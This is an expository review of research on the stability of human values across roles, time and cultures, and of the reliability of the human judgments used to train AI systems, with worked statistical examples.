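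Values conflict because an act that serves one often works against another. *Value incoherence precedes value change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of children who invent decorations for their rooms. This serves self-direction (independent thought and action) and also stimulation, because the children are trying something new, but their independence makes conformity harder to pursue. If we put compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite, the ten values form a circle. The higher people rate one value, the higher they tend to rate its neighbours and the lower its opposites. Hundreds of studies have found this pattern, with some differences between cultures.

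*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) describes the two main questionnaires for measuring values. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 57 terms from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, they read short descriptions of imaginary people, such as a woman who hopes others will recognise her achievements, and say how similar each person is to them.

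Most people rate most values as important, so researchers usually subtract a person's average rating from each of their ratings. If Ana rates benevolence 6 and her average is 5, while Ben rates it 5 and his average is 3, Ana scores +1 and Ben +2. Benevolence therefore has a higher priority for Ben even though his rating is lower. The subtraction also creates some artificial conflict between values. If ten equally variable scores must add to zero for each person, they will correlate at −.11 on average, even if the original ratings were unrelated. But the subtraction doesn't explain why particular values are opposed, so it can't produce the circle alone.

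### The same value at home and at school

In *One and Not the Same*, Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo (2012) tested whether values hold across situations. About 4,000 adolescents in Israel and Germany rated the importance of 12 qualities, such as being creative, polite, helpful or successful. They rated the whole list separately as a family member, a student, and an Israeli or German. The table shows how family ratings correlated with school ratings among adolescents from each country's majority group.

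| | Israel | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | .44 | .52 |
| Achievement | .35 | .55 |
| Conformity | .48 | .49 |
| Benevolence | .21 | .43 |

The correlations across the three pairs of roles averaged .42 in Israel and .52 in Germany. Each score combined only three ratings, and reliability averaged about .65. Without measurement error, the average correlations would be roughly .65 and .80, so adolescents mostly kept their rank order from one role to another. The correlation was lowest for benevolence, the value most relevant to Ana's gifts to her friend.

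These figures are much higher than Newcomb's .14 for behaviour at summer camp, but they come from ratings of the same words at one sitting. The adolescents could have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them. They often gave different answers instead, which suggests that the role made a real difference to them.

Immigrant and minority adolescents also rated their values as members of their ethnic group. In Israel, these ratings correlated positively with those for the other roles. In Germany, among adolescents from Turkish and former Soviet families, the correlations for self-direction and conformity were negative, between −.23 and −.41. Those who valued independence more than others at school tended to value it less than others as members of their ethnic group. Daniel and colleagues suggest that these adolescents may see conforming to their ethnic culture as an act of independence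 from the society around them. If so, their deeper aim may have stayed the same across roles. Even then, a system built on the assumption that "independence" means the same thing in every role would tend to rank these adolescents in reverse order.

### Values in the moment

Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, studied which values people pursue from moment to moment. An app prompted 374 people in Poland seven times a day for a week. Each time, they wrote what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and whether they had chosen to do it. They also rated how important nine aims had been to them during the activity, such as enjoying themselves, avoiding danger or helping people they cared about. They reported 13,873 acts in total.

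The ratings reproduced Schwartz's circle for freely chosen acts, but not for acts that other people or circumstances had imposed. About 31 percent of the acts were imposed, so a learner should find out whether a person had a choice before it infers values from what they did. If Ana's employer sends her to buy flowers for a client, her purchase is weak evidence of how much she cares for the client.

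People's priorities during these acts differed substantially from their general priorities. Skimina and colleagues conclude that a value's importance in the moment depends more on the situation than on the person's general values. But people may still have kept their rank order relative to one another. For example, if almost everyone cares more about enjoyment at dinner than usual, those who generally care about it most may still do so at dinner. Everyday life also limits which values people can act on. Someone washing the dishes, for instance, has little chance to help a stranger.

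The circle can be stable even if each person's priorities are not. In Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), *Between- and within-person structures of value traits and value states*, adults answered a general questionnaire and reported on their daily acts for a week. They did this three times, five to seven weeks apart. The relations between values stayed much the same whether the researchers compared different people or different moments in one person's life. So if Ana cares more than usual about novelty on some occasion, we can expect her to care less about conformity then, but we still can't predict when she will care about novelty.

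### Values over months and years

Several studies have followed the same people for years. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) surveyed 1,599 Dutch people seven times over 12 years. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues) followed 270 people in their twenties for eight years. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) had 2,875 Australians pick the most and least important value in each of 21 sets of five, and again two years later. The table also includes a small pilot study by Daniel and colleagues.

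| | People | Time between measurements | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel and colleagues | 48 adolescents | 24 days | .49 |
| Lake and colleagues | Australians aged 18 to 75 | 2 years | .55 |
| Vecchione and colleagues | Young adults | 4 years | .69, then .77 |
| Leijen and colleagues | Dutch people aged 16 to 84 | 1 to 3 years | .53 |
| Leijen and colleagues | The same people | 12 years | .44 |

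The Dutch results help separate real change from noise. The correlation was about .53 whether one year or three had passed, and still .44 after twelve. If people's values had been changing quickly, the correlation would have fallen much further. Most of the gap between .53 and 1 must therefore come from things that vary within a year, such as moods and careless answers. If noise alone limits the correlation to .53, then .44 after twelve years corresponds to about .83 without noise (.44 / .53). People's priorities can last for many years even though a single questionnaire measures them poorly.

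Values also seem steadier than choices between lotteries, but this may be partly because a value score often averages several answers. People's descriptions of their own attitude to risk are a closer comparison, and they are about as stable as values.

A value can be more stable in people who consider it important. Lake and colleagues estimated how strongly scores correlated over two years at different points in the range of scores. For power over resources, the correlation was .92 among people who gave the value a high priority (around the 80th percentile) and .25 among those who gave it a low one (around the 20th). On average, values were less stable than personality traits (.55 against .75), but at the 80th percentile they were about as stable as traits. Benevolence was an exception. The correlation for caring about people close to oneself was .50 at both percentiles. Even if Ana gives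 this value a very high priority, a learner can't assume that it is unusually stable.

Stability also varies with age. Over the 12 years of the Dutch study, the correlation averaged .34 among Millennials, .43 in Generation X, .47 among baby boomers and .40 in the oldest generation. Smallenbroek and colleagues found that average priorities in two German samples kept changing up to about age 40. As people grew older, they cared more about self-transcendence and conservation and less about self-enhancement.

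Children's and adolescents' values change more. In 13 samples with 7,126 young people, Daniel and colleagues found that priorities tended to change more later if they fitted the circle poorly at first, for example because a young person rated opposing values as equally important. The researchers suggest that inner conflict drives this change. Careless answers could also explain some of the result, since they would make a child's priorities look both incoherent and changeable.

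Major events can shift values, but often not for long. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* reports that security became more important to Finnish adolescents after the attacks of 11 September 2001, then soon returned to its earlier level. During the 2006 war with Lebanon, young Israelis gave more weight to security, tradition and power, and less to benevolence and universalism. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, a review of 25 adult samples, found that people mostly kept their rank order relative to one another, even through potentially life-changing transitions, and that their priorities changed little. An assistant that learned Ana's values during a war or an epidemic should check them again afterwards.

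### Source of choices or settled self-description?

People may give stable answers about their values because those values have a lasting influence on their choices, or just because they have a settled way of describing themselves. The same is true of self-described attitudes to risk. If values do influence choices, they should also predict behaviour.

Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues tested this in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (2019). They asked 703 people in Poland how often they had done each of 209 things in the past year. Most correlations between values and single acts were weak. How much people valued caring for those close to them had a correlation of −.01 with how often they donated to charity. The correlation was only .05 for valuing equality and protection for all people, even though charity usually helps strangers.

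For each value, the researchers then combined the ten acts that correlated most strongly with it into a total. These totals correlated with the values at .32 on average, which accounts for about 10 percent of the variation. If scores follow a bell curve and we pick two people at random, the one who cares more about a value will do more of these acts about 60 percent of the time.

Even this figure is probably too high, because the researchers selected the acts after seeing the results. If none of the 209 acts had anything to do with a value, the ten largest correlations in a sample of this size would still average about .09 by chance. If those ten acts were also unrelated to one another, their total would correlate with the value at

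10 × .09 / √10 ≈ .28

Acts that tend to go together, such as praying and attending religious services, would give a lower figure. Still, much of the .32 could be due to chance. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the strongest results, .45 for both tradition and independent thought. Tradition correlated at .33 with attending religious services, and independent thought at .32 with buying books.

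Better evidence comes from a 2003 study by Anat Bardi and Schwartz, who decided in advance which acts should express each value. According to Skimina and colleagues, each kind of act correlated most strongly with the value it was supposed to express. These correlations were stronger for stimulation, tradition and hedonism than for benevolence, security, achievement and conformity.

Values also tend to predict behaviour better when people consider them important. Lake and colleagues cite earlier work in which tradition correlated at .66 with related behaviour two years later among people who gave it a very high priority, but at .20 among those who gave it a very low one. Results like this fit the view that strongly held values guide behaviour. But such studies usually rely on people's own reports of what they do, so someone who thinks of herself as traditional may overstate both how much she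 values tradition and how often she follows it.

Values can also influence behavior even when the two correlate weakly, because the same act can serve opposite values for different people. Suppose Ana joins a village choir to keep up a family custom, and Ben joins to try something new. Values explain both choices, but across many people like them, joining a choir would correlate with neither tradition nor stimulation. A learner could not infer which value motivated the choice from the act alone.

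The evidence suggests that values influence choices, most clearly when a person gives the value high priority and the act is closely tied to it. But the influence on a typical act is small, so the stability of people's answers about their values is a poor measure of how much those values guide what they do.

### What abstraction leaves out

A broad value applies to many choices because it leaves out most of the details that distinguish them. Suppose a learner knows that Ana ranks benevolence above universalism. This ranking is consistent with her giving eight dollars to a friend and two to a stranger, but also with her giving eight and seven, or three and one. If two friends ask for help on the same day, benevolence is a reason to help both, and her ranking of the ten values doesn't show how she would divide the money between them.

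Broad categories can also hide opposite trends. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* examined how well values predict a person's age. Setionago (2026) reports in *How your personal values change as you age* that the study analysed answers from 80,814 people. Four broad groups of values explained about 4 percent of the variation in age, while 20 specific items explained about 12 percent. Within benevolence, older people cared more about being attuned to others' needs but less about actively helping. An average of the two would show little difference between a young person who wants to help and an older one who wants to listen. The study predicted age rather than choices, but a learner that used only the average would lose the same information when deciding what kind of help Ana wants to give.

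Narrower aims make choices easier to predict, but they apply to fewer choices. A learner that knows Ana wants to help friends who have lost their jobs can predict what she will do when another friend becomes unemployed, but not how she will treat a cousin with gambling debts. Her broad values suggest that she will care about the cousin's welfare, but the learner still couldn't tell whether she would show it by paying the debts or by refusing to.

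## Do surveys across cultures measure the same values?

A learner that knows nothing about Ana could start from values that people hold everywhere, if there are any. Researchers have looked for them by asking people in dozens of countries the same questions. If people in very different societies give similar answers, they probably share something that doesn't depend on local circumstances. Differences are harder to interpret, because these surveys compare different people in different places. If people abroad care more about security than people in Ana's country, Ana wouldn't necessarily care more about it after moving there, since she grew up elsewhere. The people abroad may also have understood the question differently.

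### An order of values that most countries share

*Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared average ratings of Schwartz's ten values in 63 nations. The data came from representative or nearly representative samples of adults in 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 and about 19,000 college students in 54. Benevolence ranked first in all three groups, closely followed by self-direction and universalism, and power ranked last. A typical nation's ratings correlated at about .9 with the average of the other nations.

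The black African samples were the main exception. They put conformity first and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. African teachers' ratings correlated with the worldwide average at .80 and African students' at .73, but each African nation's ratings correlated with the others' at more than .9, so these samples seem to share their own ranking of values. The data were also poor in six samples, including ones from Fiji, Thailand and Uganda, where the ratings did not clearly separate several of the values. Schwartz and Bardi note that rating abstract words out of context on a numerical scale does not suit everyone.

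The wording of the questions probably doesn't explain the shared order, because the researchers used 39 language versions of the questionnaire. They also split the questions for each value into random halves, and the two halves gave similar orders. They suggest that the order is shared because every society depends on cooperation within families and other close groups, so parents and teachers everywhere encourage helpfulness and loyalty, but they did not test this explanation.

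These correlations compare national averages, and averaging can make nations look alike even when individuals differ. If each sample had 200 people, the reasoning behind the Spearman-Brown formula implies that a sample's average ratings could correlate at .92 with the worldwide average even if any two people's ratings correlated at only about .03. The real correlation between individuals must be higher, because true differences between nations also lower the .92, but we can't tell how much higher from national averages.

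### Most variation lies within countries

Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, looked at individuals as well as averages. They surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries with about 90 percent of the world's population. To choose their questions, they ran experiments with real money and kept the questions that best predicted what people did in the experiments. Some questions offered hypothetical choices, such as a sum today or a larger one in 12 months, with the amounts adjusted to each country's typical income. Others asked people to rate themselves, for example on how willing they were to take risks.

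About four in five pairs of countries differed by more than chance would plausibly produce. But differences between countries accounted for only a small share of the variation among people. The table's second column shows how much weight the researchers gave to questions about specific amounts of money rather than self-ratings.

| | Share of variation between countries | Weight of questions about amounts |
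|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | 71% |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 64% |
| Returning favours | 12.0% | 52% |
| Risk-taking | 9.0% | 47% |
| Trust | 8.2% | none |
| Punishing unfairness | 7.0% | none |

The true shares are higher, because random error adds to the variation within countries but mostly cancels out in national averages. According to Falk and colleagues, single questions of this kind usually have retest correlations between .5 and .6. If half of the variation in answers is error, every share in the table doubles, to 27 percent for patience, but most of the variation would still lie within countries.

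Nationality is a weak guide to what a particular person wants. Average altruism was 0.26 standard deviations above the world mean in the United States, Canada and Australia, and 0.22 below it in Eastern Europe. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the first group would be more altruistic than a random person from the second only about 64 percent of the time.

Some relationships between preferences and other characteristics held almost everywhere, but others varied by country. Women were more averse to risk than men in 95 percent of countries. Patience, however, rose until middle age and then fell in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD, whereas elsewhere it fell steadily with age. A learner that inferred the relationship between age and patience from German data would make systematic mistakes in many other countries.

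### Are countries' values moving apart?

Interviewers for the World Values Survey have questioned representative samples of adults since 1981. By 2022 they had completed seven rounds, and 76 countries had taken part in at least two. Forty questions about values appeared in every round, and the countries' average answers to 27 of them grew further apart. Differences between countries grew by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42 percent on whether children should learn obedience. Between each country's first and latest rounds, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan.

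Most of this divergence happened in the first five rounds. The largest gap opened between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while countries in the same region became more alike. Disagreement within countries showed no general trend.

This is compatible with the shared ranking of values that Schwartz and Bardi found, because the two surveys measure different things. People who rank benevolence first can still disagree about whether divorce is justifiable. Agreement on broad aims may therefore give a learner little help with the questions on which people most want their own views respected.

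The World Values Survey also samples different people each time. Australia's average answer can change because individuals change their minds, or because younger people with different views replace older ones. So even a large change in a country's average is weak evidence that any one person's values are unstable.

A more recent survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies covered 150 everyday norms, or unwritten rules about what is appropriate in which situations. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* points out that one society can be more permissive than another in general, about a certain behaviour, or about that behaviour in a certain situation. Societies can differ in the same ways as Ana and Ben, whose gifts differed in overall size and in how they depended on the recipient.

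The same value may affect people's choices differently in different cultures. *Cultural and personal values interact to predict divorce* reports that people who care about tradition and conformity are less likely to divorce, and those who care about self-direction and pleasure are more likely to. These values had a stronger influence in cultures that emphasise autonomy. One possible reason is that strong social pressure leaves people less room to act on their own values. To predict someone's choices, a learner would then need to know where they live as well as how much they care about tradition.

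### Whom should a self-driving car save?

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.6 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website saw two possible outcomes of an unavoidable accident involving a self-driving car and chose the one they preferred. The outcomes varied in nine respects, including the number of victims, their age and whether they were crossing the road legally.

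The strongest preferences worldwide were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for elderly ones. The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters based on their preferences. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in an Eastern cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The preference for saving humans over pets was weaker in a Southern cluster, mostly Latin American countries and places with French influence. The same clusters appeared among visitors who relied only on the pictures, so differences in language probably didn't produce them.

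The visitors were volunteers, and Awad and colleagues warn against treating their answers as conclusive evidence of what each society wants. Volunteers may also be less typical of the population in some countries than in others, so some of the differences between countries may reflect who visits such websites. But countries that were culturally closer to the United States on World Values Survey data also tended to have preferences closer to American ones in the experiment (a correlation of .49), which would be unlikely if the national differences were just accidents of sampling.

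The experiment also forced people to choose between victims. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed. When people had to favour men or women, 87.7 percent chose to save women. When they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9 percent did. About 80 percent wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally.

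If 80 percent of visitors to the original experiment had ignored age when they chose, the gap between young and elderly characters could have been at most 20 percentage points, even if everyone else had always saved the young. The actual gap was 49 points. Unless the visitors held very different views from Bigman and Gray's participants, many people must favour the young when forced to choose, even though they would rather the car didn't consider age. A system trained only on these forced choices would learn whom people tend to save, but not that they prefer equal treatment.

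In their *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad and colleagues object that the wording made equal treatment attractive, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. Bigman and Gray had already tried a less appealing wording of the equal-treatment option, which described deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender, fitness and status, but support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

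Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had used sliders to show how much each feature should matter. Visitors could put a slider in the middle to favour equal treatment. Most still favoured the young, but they preferred equal treatment of people of high and low social status, although their earlier choices had favoured high status. Each slider started at a position based on the visitor's earlier choices, which may have worked as a default and made the two sets of answers look more alike. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the different methods may measure one stable set of preferences in different ways, or may bring out different parts of preferences that are inconsistent and not yet settled.

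### When the same score means different things

Surveys can rank countries differently on what sounds like the same preference. Falk and colleagues compared their measure of patience with a World Values Survey question about whether children should learn thrift. Across 60 countries, the correlation was only .09. Their measure of altruism had a correlation of .20 with a question about doing something for the good of society. The questions may measure different things, or they may work differently in different countries.

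Researchers check the second possibility by testing for measurement invariance, the condition that a question measures the same thing, on the same scale, in different groups. The usual test assumes that people's answers depend on an underlying value:

answer = starting point + loading × value + error

The starting point is the answer we expect from someone whose value is zero, and the loading is how much the answer rises when the value rises by one unit. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* explains the three levels of the test:

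| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect the value | Whether the value has the same basic content |
| Metric | The loadings | How strongly the value goes with other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The loadings and the starting points | Average levels of the value |

Suppose people in countries A and B care equally about benevolence, which researchers measure with three questions, all with loadings of 1. People in country B might use the scale differently in either of two ways.

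| | Helping | Loyalty | Forgiveness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Country B, if everyone marks one point lower | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Country B, if "forgiveness" is badly translated | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

In both cases, people in country B wrongly appear to care one point less about benevolence. The test can detect the bad translation, because a real difference in benevolence would lower all three answers by the same amount. But it can't detect that everyone in country B marks one point lower, because a real difference of one point would produce exactly the same answers. Passing the test therefore doesn't prove that the averages are comparable, though failing it is a warning that they may not be.

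Researchers can correct for a uniform shift by subtracting each group's average rating across all its values, as Schwartz and Bardi did. This would not help if people in one country also avoided both ends of the scale. Suppose people in country A rate benevolence 6 and power 2, while people in country B, who have the same values, answer 5 and 3. The gap between the two ratings is half as large in country B, but their order is the same. Findings about the order of values are therefore more trustworthy than findings about how far apart they are.

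People in different cultures use rating scales differently, but this doesn't always affect comparisons much. In 1995, Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson reported that students in Japan and Taiwan chose the middle of scales more often than students in the United States and Canada, while the Americans chose the ends most often. Adjusting for these habits hardly changed how the countries' average answers compared.

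When questions fail a test of comparability across countries, researchers can drop the questions or countries that differ most, let a minority of the questions work differently in each country, or use newer methods that tolerate small differences. The questions about values in the European Social Survey have comparable loadings across countries, which means that answers are about as strongly related to the underlying values in one country as in another. Their intercepts, the answers expected from people who hold a value to the same degree, are comparable only within some groups of countries. Researchers can therefore use the questions to study how values relate to age or political attitudes in each country, but can compare average levels only within those groups.

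### Do failed tests undermine the World Values Survey?

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel combined answers from the World Values Survey into indexes. One of these, emancipative values, measures support for individual freedom and equality. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested the indexes for invariance, meaning whether they measure the same thing in different countries. According to a summary by the Russian research laboratory LCSR (2015), they found that the indexes did not, and that the statistical model fitted the data poorly. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, reports trying a similar test and finding differences so large that the software failed to produce a solution.

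Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, reply that arithmetic causes much of this failure. When nearly everyone in a country gives the same answer to a question, that answer can't correlate strongly with anything. Suppose half the people in one country accept divorce, and the same half accept abortion. The two answers then correlate perfectly. In another country, 98 percent accept divorce and half accept abortion. Even if everyone who accepts abortion also accepts divorce, the correlation can't exceed .14. The test could then indicate that the questions work differently, although people in both countries understand them in the same way.

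Welzel and colleagues prefer to judge an index by whether it relates to other variables as theory predicts. They also see an index as defined by its parts, much as a cost-of-living index combines rent and food whether or not the two rise together. If so, the parts need not correlate in every country.

*Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, 2023) answers that statistical methods designed for ordered categories can deal with the fact that response scales have endpoints. It also argues that the proposed alternative is circular, because comparing an index with other variables across countries already assumes that its scores are comparable. The title of a commentary by Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) states a related objection: *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*. If half the thermometers in Europe read three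 degrees too high, temperature readings across the continent would still correlate with latitude, but we couldn't use them to tell whether Paris is warmer than Vienna.

In *Against the Mainstream* (2023), Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert argue that the standard tests are inconclusive when countries' averages differ widely. Their arithmetic shows that a failed test doesn't prove that people understand the questions differently. But it doesn't show that the averages are comparable either, so saying how much more people in one country value freedom than people in another still requires separate evidence.

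This dispute affects the growing gap between countries less, because the gap appears in single questions as well as in indexes. If Pakistanis and Australians had always used a scale differently, that constant difference would cancel out when we compare each country with its own past. One part of the emancipative values index also passed a less strict test of comparability, which allows small differences between countries. That part covers personal choices such as divorce and abortion, which are among the subjects where countries have moved furthest apart.

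### Comparing oneself with the neighbours

The reference-group effect can distort survey comparisons between cultures, because people judge themselves by comparison with those around them. Suppose Ana gives eight dollars to people in need where most people give ten, while Ben gives six where most people give three. On a survey, Ana may rate her generosity lower than Ben rates his, although she gives more. The usual invariance tests can miss this effect because it can affect every question about generosity equally.

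In 2002, Steven Heine, Darrin Lehman and colleagues tested for this effect. Experts on both cultures agreed that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, but standard questionnaires did not show it. When the researchers told people which group to compare themselves with, the expected differences grew. Differences were also larger between people of different cultural backgrounds within one country than between people in different countries. People within one country presumably share a standard of comparison.

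The data from Falk and colleagues fit this explanation well. People choosing between specific sums have less need to compare themselves with their neighbours, so their choices should differ more between countries than self-ratings do. In the table above, measures that give more weight to specific amounts always have a larger share of variation between countries. But there are only six measures, and other explanations are possible. A person's choice between money now and money next year may also depend on how reliable payments are in their country, even though the researchers asked everyone to assume there was no inflation.

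The reference-group effect probably doesn't explain the shared order of values. If people rated each value only by comparison with their neighbours, the average ratings for benevolence and power would both fall near the middle of the scale, so no common order would appear.

### People who live in two cultures

Migrants have lived in two cultures, so studying them is the closest thing to a test of whether a new setting changes a person's values. Comparing them with people who stayed isn't enough, because those who leave may have been different from the start.

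In a study published in 2014, Anat Bardi and colleagues followed people who had moved from Poland to Britain. Soon after arriving, the migrants already had values that suited their new lives, which suggests that people with such values are more likely to move. Their values then also changed to fit the new setting. The researchers found less evidence of such change among police recruits and university students, whose lives had changed less. A learner's model of Ana's values from before she emigrated would therefore probably become partly out of date, but she wouldn't necessarily come to resemble the average person in her new country.

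Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues surveyed migrants of Finnish descent before and after they left Russia for Finland. The migrants' average priorities shifted soon after the move, but later moved back towards their original levels. Some of the initial shift may therefore have been a reaction to moving rather than to Finnish culture. These averages don't show how much each migrant changed.

People's values can differ between settings even when they don't move. Adolescents from immigrant families in Germany rated independence differently at school than as members of their ethnic group. Someone who has lived in two cultures may have two sets of priorities and use whichever fits the occasion, in which case a single questionnaire would record only one set.

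Asking bilinguals questions in each of their languages can change the cultural setting without changing where anyone lives. In 2006, Nairán Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues reported that people who spoke both Spanish and English described themselves as more extraverted, agreeable and conscientious in English. English speakers in the United States differed from Spanish speakers in Mexico in the same way. Each language may bring out a different cultural side of the same person. But an English version that was easier to agree with would produce the same gap in both comparisons.

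Anne-Wil Harzing gave students in 24 countries the same questionnaire, which about half answered in English and the rest in their own language. In results published in 2005, differences between countries were smaller among those who answered in English. Some of the apparent difference in national values therefore depends on the language of the questionnaire.

Language can also affect moral choices. In 2014, Albert Costa and colleagues asked people whether they would push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five others. Twenty percent of those who read the question in their native language said yes, compared with 33 percent of those who read it in a foreign one. The researchers suggest that a foreign language provokes weaker emotions. If so, an assistant that talks to Ana in her second language could get a different answer to the same question than one that uses her first.

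## How stable are the human judgments used to train AI?

Developers who train AI systems on human judgments usually ask each person about an item only once, so they can't tell whether that person would give the same answer a week later. A few researchers have asked the same people the same questions again, either to test how stable the judgments are or to estimate how well a model could predict them.

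### Choosing between kidney patients

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, such as their number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. They judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the facts and the patients reordered each time so that people would not recognise the pairs.

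The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions. These people were probably more careful than average, so the study may underestimate how often people change their answers.

Response stability is the share of times a person made their most common choice for a repeated pair of patients. If Ana picks the same patient in eight out of ten showings, her response stability is 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual choice between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and changed their choice more often when the facts were evenly divided.

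These percentages represent more inconsistency than they seem to. Someone who departs from their usual choice 20 percent of the time will give different answers on two showings of the same pair about 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Even someone who flipped a coin every time would seem to have a usual choice, because the flips usually don't split evenly. Over six to ten showings, they would depart from that choice only 34 to 38 percent of the time on average. A rate of 20 percent is therefore more than halfway from perfect consistency to pure chance.

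People changed their answers more often when the two options were nearly equal by their own standards, when they considered more facts, and when they took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise. But the Boltzmann formula also predicts more changes in close cases, even if a person's weights stay the same, because a small random influence can change the answer.

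To look for changes in the weights themselves, the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. They then used the models from two sessions to predict the person's choices for 10,000 random new pairs, and calculated

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80 percent of the pairs and chance would produce 50 percent, model stability is 0.6. Stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −.12). Each model is based on only 60 answers, so someone who answers inconsistently will produce different models even if their weights stay the same. This may be why response stability and model stability correlated at .65. The decline over time is better evidence of real change, since random errors should lower agreement by the same amount whether sessions are one day apart or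 ten.

### What kind of change was it?

The researchers split the participants at the median of each measure, which produced four groups.

| | People | How their models changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable models | 147 | They relied on fewer facts over time |
| Stable answers, unstable models | 49 | They started with more facts, then also relied on fewer |
| Unstable answers, stable models | 55 | They kept using many facts in much the same way |
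| Unstable answers, unstable models | 153 | They kept using many facts but changed how much each one counted |

Most of these patterns have more than one possible explanation. Someone who comes to rely on one or two facts may have worked out what matters most to her, or she may be tired and looking for a shortcut. A system should follow her later answers in the first case and her earlier ones in the second. Someone who keeps changing how much weight she gives each fact may have no settled view, may be judging each case separately, or may be answering carelessly. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that even repeated choices aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and they call for studies that also ask people for their reasons.

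People with less stable judgments were harder to predict. Neural networks trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's pooled answers, but that model made more mistakes than the individual networks for every group.

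Part of the gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict random answers. But in three of four tests, errors for the least stable group also grew with the number of questions since training. Constant noise would not cause that, so either these people's preferences or how they answered questions must have shifted within two weeks.

### Judging the same chatbot response again

People may behave differently when rating chatbots than when choosing between imaginary patients. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small but direct test of chatbot ratings. Eighty-seven people compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, one response drew on stored information about the person and the other did not. Ten people repeated some of their comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

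When raters repeated 75 comparisons, they preferred the same response 68 percent of the time. Agreement was 74 percent when they had originally called one response much better, and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore built and tested their model using only the strong preferences, which were 291 of the 821 judgments. This makes the data more reliable but gives the model little information about comparisons where the preference is slight.

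Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a program to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated in each of two existing datasets. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot are. The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, which was true of 19.9 percent of the pairs in PRISM and 35.7 percent of those in PluriHarms.

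Both figures include differences that may be reasonable. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 70 had the same prompt but different responses, and a person can like one response better than another. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests. The researchers considered three of these pairs equivalent, and in the other four they expected people to rate one request as more harmful. For example, they thought a request for pupils' personal details was worse than a question about how a school records grades. About 106 of the 240 differences counted in the 35.7 percent figure went in the direction they expected.

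The three equivalent pairs are a better test of how much wording matters. In about 29 percent of cases, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 15 points, and in 17 percent they differed by more than 30. One person gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems the maximum harm rating of 100, and gave a reworded version of the same request a 0.

### Is there a preference behind the rating?

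Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether people's ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine those ratings. They propose four categories and apply them to 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person rated identical responses to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart.

| Category | What the rating reflects | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
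| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | A friendly reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's words, rated 47 and 1 | 4 |
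| Genuine preference | A real attitude, which may not be settled yet | A reply agreeing with a claim about people who lead insurrections, rated 63 and 85 | 1 |

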